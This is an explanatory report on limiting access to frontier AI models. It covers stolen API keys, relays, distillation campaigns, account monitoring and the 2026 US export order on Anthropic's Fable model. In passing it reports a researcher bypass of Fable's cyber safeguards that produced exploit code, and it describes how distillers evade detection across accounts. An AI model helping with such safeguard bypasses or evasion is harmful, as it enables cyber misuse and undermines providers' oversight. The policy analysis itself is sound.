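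Logging doesn't stop thieves from using stolen credentials, but it is often how a company finds out. Bedrock automatically records which model an account called and when, but it records prompts and answers only if the customer turns that on. Sysdig observed some thieves avoiding accounts with prompt logging and others turning it off. Turning it off shows up in the automatic record, so a customer who watches for that change gets an early warning. Each request looks legitimate on its own, so the other signs are in the overall pattern, such as a jump in volume or requests to models the company never uses. A company that leaves its AI bill to the finance department may not check for these signs until the end of the month.

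### Who should pay for stolen use

When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the customer usually pays the bill. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for any use of its products that breaks the agreement. Google's "shared responsibility" model requires customers to secure their own credentials. Unit 42 finds that victims have very little recourse to recover the money.

Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month. A thief ran up $82,314 on their account in two days in February 2026. Google cited shared responsibility. The developers said that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them, and asked why Google had not paused an account whose spending had risen more than 450-fold. People with an ordinary consumer subscription to Gemini could not overspend by accident,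 as Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* noted, but developers who paid by use had no such protection.

There are fair arguments for making customers pay for stolen use. Only the customer can keep a key out of published code or tell whether a surge in use is theft rather than a successful product launch. If cloud providers always refunded stolen use, customers would take less care, and some would blame a thief for bills they had run up themselves.

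Google's position is much weaker where its own design caused the exposure. It had long told developers that they could safely publish a certain kind of key, such as one used to display a map on a website, because the key only identified a project for billing. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported that if someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, the published key also gave access to Gemini, without warning. The security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys on the public internet, including one on a website associated with Google. New keys were "Unrestricted" by default, so they worked with every service the project had turned on. Google initially considered this behaviour intended, then began to detect and block leaked keys.

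Developers who followed Google's old advice were not careless. The owners of the project with the €54,000 bill seem to have followed it, since the thief used an unrestricted key meant for web browsers. Google refused a refund because the requests came from their project, which was true but didn't address their complaint that someone else had sent them. Google says it is committed to "shared fate" with its customers in cloud security, and it could begin to act on that by sharing the losses caused by its own defaults.

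US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so card issuers have good reason to spot fraud quickly. Like a card issuer, a cloud provider is well placed to limit fraud, because it sees usage across thousands of accounts, sets the defaults, and can search the public internet for leaked keys. Forgiving a bill probably also costs the provider less than the invoiced amount, at least when it runs its own model, because the list price includes its profit. It would lose more if it owed part of the price to another developer.

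Liability also affects how hard a provider tries to keep restricted users out. If the account holder has to pay for stolen use, the provider earns revenue from the theft and has less reason to look for it. A provider that bore the loss itself would save money by catching thieves, including any who were giving restricted users access.

It would be reasonable to hold the cloud provider responsible for setting safe defaults and the customer responsible for the consequences of changing them. New accounts would start with restricted keys and a low spending cap, and customers who wanted more would have to ask. Google has moved some way towards this. Replying to the owners of the €54,000 project, a Google employee wrote that accounts on the lowest paid tier are now capped at $250 a month by default, and that Google was moving to disable unrestricted keys.

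These changes have not protected everyone. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a family that owns a tyre shop in Brazil describes a theft in June 2026. Google's billing threshold reportedly rose from 2,000 to 20,000 reais (about $400 to several thousand dollars) in 31 minutes during the theft, with no pause for review. The writer also says Google has refunded victims of similar thefts. If so, relief may depend on a victim's persistence or publicity. Forum posts give only the customer's side, but the bills and refusals they describe are consistent with Unit 42's findings.

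### Theft for resale and theft to evade a restriction

Most of the documented thieves wanted to make money. In CrowdStrike's case, the requests varied so much in size that they appeared to come from many customers paying the thief. A thief who resells access has no reason to care where the customers live or whether a provider would accept them. Some criminals steal access for their own use because capable models are expensive. One intruder built a private AI system inside a victim's cloud and ordered more processors for it. CrowdStrike has also seen attackers run up a bill just to hurt the victim.

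The best evidence of someone in a restricted country using a stolen account is a student's coursework, which Sysdig found among the prompts it collected in 2024. The coursework was a final-year project, written in Russian, about a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. The names in it showed that the author was at a university in Russia, where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian, but people speak Russian in many countries, and only this prompt contained enough detail to prove where its author was.

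The student may not have stolen anything. Sysdig believes the prompts went through a bot hosted outside Russia, so the student could have been using someone else's service without knowing where its access came from. A thief can thus make money by reselling stolen access to people who want to evade restrictions on a model. Unit 42 cites regional restrictions and high prices as reasons for the growth of relays.

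The rest of Sysdig's sample suggests that few users were trying to get around a country rule. About 95% of the content was role-play. English accounted for 80% of the prompts and Korean for 10%, and Russian and several other languages made up the rest. Many users probably wanted a free chatbot, or one without the usual content filters. The sample is seriously biased, however, because Sysdig could read only the prompts of intruders who had not checked for logging, and an intelligence service would presumably have checked.

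Storm-2139 is just as ambiguous. Microsoft's chart of the network places users in China and Russia, but also in Britain, the United States, India and the Netherlands. Three users Microsoft discovered later appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, and seem not to have broken any content rule. They had little need to evade content filters or regional restrictions, so the low price most likely attracted them.

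Unit 42 writes that rival states could use relays to train their own models cheaply, but describes no case of one doing so with stolen keys. Public evidence shows that restricted users sometimes end up on stolen accounts, but not how many do, or that any government has stolen keys to use a model it could not buy.

### Beyond the thief

All four test cases pass a credential check. The person in a blocked country and the Singapore subsidiary have keys that the provider issued to their own accounts, so measures against theft do not affect them.

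A relay's customer is more exposed to such measures. If fewer stolen keys are for sale, the relay has to pay more for access, its discount shrinks and its service becomes less reliable. The $60 subscription service announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. A relay that uses paid accounts or promotional offers would not be affected.

Credential theft is the easiest of the four cases to act against, because the account holder wants the provider to stop it. A company that is paying for someone else's prompts will cancel the key as soon as it finds out. In the other three cases, the account holder is either the restricted user or someone who profits from serving one, and will not report anything.

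## Watching what an account does

After a provider admits an account, its main remaining control is monitoring, which means recording how the account uses a model and looking for patterns that suggest abuse. Monitoring can catch customers who passed every earlier check. Even a relay with flawless documents has to send requests, and the provider can see how many it sends, when it sends them, and often what they contain. But a pattern takes time to form, and the account receives answers in the meantime.

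### Signals of abuse

An account that sends requests at the same rate day and night probably belongs to a program or to several people sharing it, since one person would stop to eat and sleep. Three US security agencies listed this among the signs of distillation in a September 2026 advisory, according to *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026). Other signs are new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, single subscriptions with as much traffic as a business, and sudden changes in the identifying details sent with requests. Each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a hospital's software may run all night, and a programmer with a deadline may use up a new subscription on the first day.

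Links between accounts are harder to explain away. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts that shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic traced them to DeepSeek.

The content of requests can reveal the most, though often only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send that, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, somebody is probably collecting training data. Anthropic also looks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, because a rival can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

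Some abuse doesn't show in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company disrupted, describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for ordinary role-play, and nothing in the conversations showed that the studio was advertising its service as fully human.

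### Who can see the signals on a cloud platform

Suppose a relay spreads its accounts across Anthropic's own API, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. On its own API, Anthropic can compare prompts and payment cards across accounts. On Foundry, Anthropic sees the prompts, but Microsoft has the billing details. On Bedrock, AWS has both, so Anthropic gets at most some metadata. If the relay used one card to pay for an account on each service, none of the three companies could see the connection from its own records.

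Anthropic found relays using networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect.

Bedrock's logs don't fill the gap, because they include prompts and answers only if the customer turns that setting on, and a relay operator has no reason to.

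Providers also promise some customers zero data retention, meaning they do not keep prompts and answers after replying. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot compare it with earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and that used a zero-retention service to hide their prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

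The following month, Anthropic changed its policy for Fable, its flagship model, so that it could retain customer data to check for misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some large customers have since limited which models their employees may use, and for which tasks, because they fear for their intellectual property. Anthropic says it does not by default train on data from customers with enterprise contracts, but stored prompts can still leak. Anthropic can't keep only the abusers' prompts because it doesn't yet know which those are.

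### The campaigns Anthropic reported in September 2026

In its September report, Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) from May to July 2026. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Over ten days, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought Kimi was answering them. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

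The average number of exchanges per account shows how different these campaigns would look to a provider watching one account at a time.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
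| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An alarm set at 500 requests a day would have caught the average Alibaba account but missed the average account in every other row. Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day, few enough to pass for ordinary use. A few may have been much busier than the rest, but given these averages, Anthropic could hardly have found the network by volume alone. It would have needed to examine links between the accounts or the content of the requests.

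A campaign can continue after the provider detects it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic told Congress in a June letter that Alibaba's campaign had involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If the September figure counts the same kind of traffic, more than 120 million exchanges took place after 5 June. Either the campaign grew much larger after Anthropic spotted it, or Anthropic had at first recognised only a small part of it.

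### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic needs only evidence that an account is breaking the rules to ban it, but to accuse Alibaba or Moonshot, it also had to work out who was behind the relays. For the campaigns it disclosed in February, it compared network addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the timing of the requests also fitted its published product plans.

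Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, and several kinds of evidence pointing to one company are much stronger than a Chinese network address alone. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis from the totals Anthropic has published. The totals also depend on judgement, because companies share relays. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Anthropic competes with all these companies and gains if customers and politicians see their models as copies.

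Of the accused companies, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request outside business hours, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried as *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

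Some independent researchers were also sceptical of the earlier US claims against Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited the model with technical innovations of its own. That was in July, before Anthropic published much more detail. Even if Moonshot did collect Claude's answers, they may not explain why Kimi is good. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who think distillation alone cannot account for the speed of Chinese progress.

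### The joint advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report came out, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies say the companies use the model developers' own APIs, as well as relays, cloud platforms and aggregators, some of which automatically obscure who is sending the requests. The companies also allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

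The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but not entirely independently. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies cite the industry's own disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and that they present no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At least one detail also looks wrong, because the agencies date DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the sources. This doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

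The agencies recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious patterns, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with one another.

### Detection, and why most flagged accounts are innocent

Abusive accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent customers. If a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, a detector that catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 950 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones.

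| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 950 |
| Innocent | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Of the 10,940 flagged accounts, 950 are abusive, which is less than 9%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out more than ten innocent customers for every abuser.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 900 abusive accounts and 100 innocent ones flagged, so nine in ten flagged accounts would be abusive. It helps much less if both checks fail for the same reason. The hospital whose software runs all night, for example, would trip both an alarm for high volume and one for never going idle.

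Anthropic uses identity verification as one such second step. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can ask the user for ID and ban the account if the user fails the check. An innocent customer with a passport loses a few minutes instead of the account. But some customers don't have the right ID, and a relay can recruit real people to pass the check.

Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. This gives it more evidence, because one busy account could belong to a legitimate customer such as a hospital, but 5,000 accounts are much less likely to behave alike by coincidence. Even so, Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Many were probably automated sign-ups, but if only 1% of the blocks were mistakes, 114,000 customers wrongly lost their accounts.

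How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on what the provider records and whether customers know. According to Xataka, Anthropic began checking for Chinese time zones, proxies and domains linked to Chinese AI companies in March without telling anyone, and removed the checks after a researcher discovered them. A provider has some reason for secrecy, since abusers can avoid a signal they know about. But it can still tell customers what kinds of data it collects without publishing the rules that trigger an investigation.

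Monitoring can also expose people who never chose to deal with the provider. Because Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's investigators saw a state-owned company's internal code and live credentials, which an engineer had entered in the belief that the model was Kimi. Moonshot caused that exposure, but any provider that investigates a relay will read some strangers' prompts.

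Competition law is hardly an obstacle to detection, because each provider examines its own traffic.

### Altering the answers

When a provider bans a distiller, the distiller knows at once and moves to another account. The agencies therefore suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers instead of banning them. A provider could make the reasoning shallower or the style inconsistent, or secretly send their requests to a weaker model. It could also add controlled noise to the answers, though Help Net Security notes that this can make them less accurate and less useful.

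This is much harder on innocent users than a ban, because they don't know anything has happened. In the example above, 9,990 innocent customers would pay for one model and get something worse. They couldn't appeal, and some might act on a poor answer. SecureWorld points out that any heavy user may wonder whether this is happening to them, now that the advisory is public.

The agencies want AI safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about changes to the model, but a provider can only tell those it knows about. A doctoral student who tests a model from a personal account might publish results for the wrong model. Distillers, the intended targets, are probably more likely to notice the changes because, according to the agencies, they run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

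Altering answers requires no more personal data than detection does. It could raise a competition problem if a large provider secretly gave worse answers to a customer that was also a rival, particularly if its suspicion of the customer proved wrong. A customer who paid for the better model would also have reason to complain about the charge.

Making everyone's answers less useful for distillation seems fairer than guessing who is a distiller. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, and newer versions stop new API accounts from editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these changes cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded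 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

Those are large improvements, but OpenAI's test measures only the theft of hidden reasoning. A distiller can still train on the ordinary answers, which the provider has to show to anyone who pays. Hiding the full reasoning also makes it harder for honest developers to find out why a model made a mistake.

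### Sharing between competitors

If a campaign sends 100,000 requests a day to each of four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of the total. The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare network addresses, domains, request volumes and timing. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also agreed with OpenAI and Google to exchange information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide.

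Competition law matters most here. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make it harder for American developers to share information, and has asked Congress to help. In April the White House said it planned to help companies coordinate better, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the participants would need.

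Competition rules exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing on prices or on which customers to refuse. Telling a rival that a network address belongs to a relay is fairly different from either kind of agreement. An agreement among three leading sellers to refuse the same company is much closer to what the rules are meant to stop, especially if that company competes with them. Under a cautious arrangement, providers would share technical signs, and each would investigate and decide for itself.

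That would also limit the harm from mistakes. If every provider acted automatically on a shared list, one provider's mistake could cut a customer off from all of them in a day. Network addresses can also sometimes identify a person, while many people share a relay's address. Lawfare lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among those who pay for relays. They are breaking the providers' terms but aren't distilling anything, so a shared file that labels them as distillers would be false.

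### How late monitoring catches each case

A provider that monitors request counts can detect a thief within minutes if the thief resells access, but a more careful thief can go unnoticed for much longer. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks while attacking other organisations.

Relays attract attention because many strangers share their accounts. Anthropic caught one that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude for more than a dozen customers in a matter of days. Before Anthropic banned the account, one customer had used Claude to write a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic shut down in May was back within days.

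A relay can also supply a distiller without sending any suspicious requests. Some operators save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from such vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same trade in conversations from legitimate accounts. The provider then sees only genuine questions from real users, and the buyer never contacts the provider.

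Someone who opens an account from a blocked country may go unnoticed for weeks if they use it modestly. One researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu before Anthropic discovered the account. Meanwhile, Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use two weaker ones.

The Singapore subsidiary is the hardest case for monitoring, because it may do nothing unusual. If it distils a model, its provider might catch it after enough requests, as OpenAI apparently did when it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba. But its traffic will look like any other chatbot's if it runs a customer-service chatbot, and Anthropic will have no reason to look up its parent company.

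## Whether giving access to a model is an export

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude users by nationality, which Anthropic had no way to do. The order relied on export law, and lawyers disagree about whether a company exports a model when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

### The shutdown and the return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable, the version for general sale, came with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

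Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

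Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown seems to have taken longer than 90 minutes. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable a short prompt about once a minute, got answers until almost 10 pm.

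Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, but the cloud platforms lost the models too. AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Calls to Fable through Anthropic's API began to return errors, and new conversations in Anthropic's apps ran on an older model, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The annex named roughly 100 US organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. It returned worldwide on 1 July, and Classmethod's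 *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock that day. It returned to Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry soon after.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Their detailed terms are not public. Anthropic also announced a new classifier that blocks the bypass that led to the order in over 99% of cases, though it blocks harmless coding requests more often too. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

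None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Foreigners regained access to Fable after the government accepted the model's safeguards, which suggests that officials cared more about what Fable would do than about who was using it.

### The government's security reasons

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and used export controls only after it refused. In the letter, Lutnick described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic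 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026).

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the bypass had allowed. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than 80 security executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting its position. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable did not stop attackers from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. Officials could still reasonably worry about the next bypass, because this one became known within three days of the launch and the same safeguards were also blocking much more dangerous abilities.

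*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter.

Nationality is a poor guide to who could misuse a bypass, since it works for anyone who types it. The order barred Anthropic from serving a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal. Commerce may have chosen export law for speed, because it lets the department require a licence immediately by private letter. An executive order of 2 June, by contrast, had set up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export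 Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never issued so broad an order.

### Is a model something export law can control?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

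Both powers apply only if there is an item to control, and a model's weights are the clearest candidate. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration did not enforce that control and removed it in the November 2026 rule on compute access. Lutnick's order named the models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

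Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could also rely on an exemption for widely disseminated software. Fable was on general sale, but this argument is awkward for Anthropic because the public received only the model's answers and no software.

The limits on the military intelligence power are a bigger problem for the government. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using that power to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could rightly reply that a Chinese agency might get access through a company in Canada, but the same reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost anything that can be resold.

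Four members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Commerce could avoid some of these objections next time by publishing a technical definition of the models it wants to control. But using a model does not necessarily export it, even if the model is clearly on the control list.

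### Does an answer transfer the model?

An export usually means sending or taking an item out of the country. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Boston who shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague in the same office may be exporting them to France.

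A user of a hosted model doesn't see its weights or source code, which are the equivalent of blueprints. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review argues that, on this reading, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners in the United States who only used Fable.

Earlier official guidance also favours Anthropic. In an opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) wrote that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this reasoning to customers who use an application on a US server without downloading it. BIS concluded that this was not an export of software, even if the application contained controlled encryption and the user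 was a foreign government.

The 2014 opinion is the closer precedent because the 2009 request concerned customers who ran programs the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can read the prompts. But in 2014 BIS also wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context". An answer from Fable could itself be controlled technology if it gave a foreign user instructions for building or using a controlled cyber weapon.

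Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable. It fits the government's security concern much better than the claim that every answer transfers the model, but it covers only dangerous answers, not ordinary ones such as recipes. To justify stopping all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this.

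Distillation gives the government another argument that access is an export. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of it, so it can hardly claim that a model's answers transfer nothing of value. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. Distillation also takes a great many answers, so a limit on volume would address it more precisely than a ban on all foreign access.

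In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power to control remote access. That inference is reasonable, but the bill is weak evidence for it, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

The legal position is different when a cloud platform runs the model abroad. Bedrock can keep some Claude requests inside the EU, so copies of those models' weights must be on machines there. If the weights were a controlled item, sending them to Europe would be an export in the ordinary sense, whoever used them afterwards. Much of the commentary assumes the weights never leave the United States, which is false for some models on some platforms.

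Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may make the case moot.

### Can a provider tell who is foreign?

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. This status is separate from where people live, where they are at the moment and who owns their employer. The table assumes that giving access to a model counts as an export.

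| User | Foreign person? | Did the June order apply? | Do Anthropic's usual terms allow access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a work visa in Seattle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence in Houston | No | No | Yes |
| US citizen on a business trip to Paris | No | Probably, as it covered every destination abroad | Yes |
| US-registered company in Texas with American staff and a Chinese parent | No | No | No |

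The visa holder may have lived in Seattle for ten years, and an address check would show nothing unusual. Anthropic's ownership rule restricts the company in Texas, but the government's order does not. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location as well as nationality, because Lutnick had also required a licence for exports to any foreign destination.

The billing and network details in a cloud account don't establish a customer's citizenship. A student from Brazil can have an American bank card and address. The identity checks that developers run on some customers don't fully establish citizenship or residency either. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder has permanent residence in the United States, and a person with two nationalities can choose which passport to show.

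BIS is partly responsible for the missing records. In 2009, it told cloud providers that they did not have to ask about customers' nationality. They built their sign-up systems under that guidance, which was 17 years old when Anthropic was given 90 minutes to sort its users by nationality.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to another law firm's article on Mondaq (2026). Such data would help with customers who use their own accounts, but would do little when a company's staff share one account.

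Suppose a software firm in Chicago has 40 engineers. Thirty are US citizens or permanent residents, six are on work visas and four work from Toronto. They all use an internal coding tool that sends requests to Fable through one Bedrock account with one key. AWS can tell that the prompts come from an American company, but not which engineer wrote each one. Blocking the account would deny access to the 30 people the order allows to use Fable, while leaving it open would let the other ten keep access that the order forbids.

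The firm is better placed to sort them, because American employers must check that their staff may work in the country. It could give the tool only to the 30. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign staff can reach a model indirectly, for instance when a company's systems send their requests to it automatically. An engineer in Toronto might submit code for review without knowing that the reviewing program uses Fable. A colleague in Chicago might paste one of Fable's answers into a shared document. Sharing that answer could be an export by the firm if the answer is the controlled item, but not if only the model is.

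Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. This rule is far more workable because a provider can check whether an account belongs to a listed organisation. The government also stopped using nationality to decide who in those organisations could use Mythos. Approving 100 organisations is feasible, but Fable had far too many customers for the same approach.

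A nationality rule would also do badly on the four test cases. If people in blocked countries told the truth, it would exclude most of them, but the providers' terms already do. It would exclude the Singapore subsidiary along with every other company incorporated in Singapore, including those with American owners. A relay could pass by pooling accounts that belong to US citizens, and a thief would pass because the check would apply to the victim's nationality.

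### The comparison with encryption

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption. It investigated the author of PGP, a free encryption program, for exporting munitions. According to Solicitors Journal (2026), the policy failed because equivalent software became available around the world, and the restrictions then hurt American companies with no real security benefit. Web browsers now routinely use encryption that would have been illegal to export at the time.

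Fable resembles encryption in some ways. It is a general-purpose tool that defenders need as much as attackers do, and it has foreign substitutes. Anthropic's tests showed that a Chinese model could reproduce the result that had alarmed officials, and an American order to Anthropic cannot withdraw that model.

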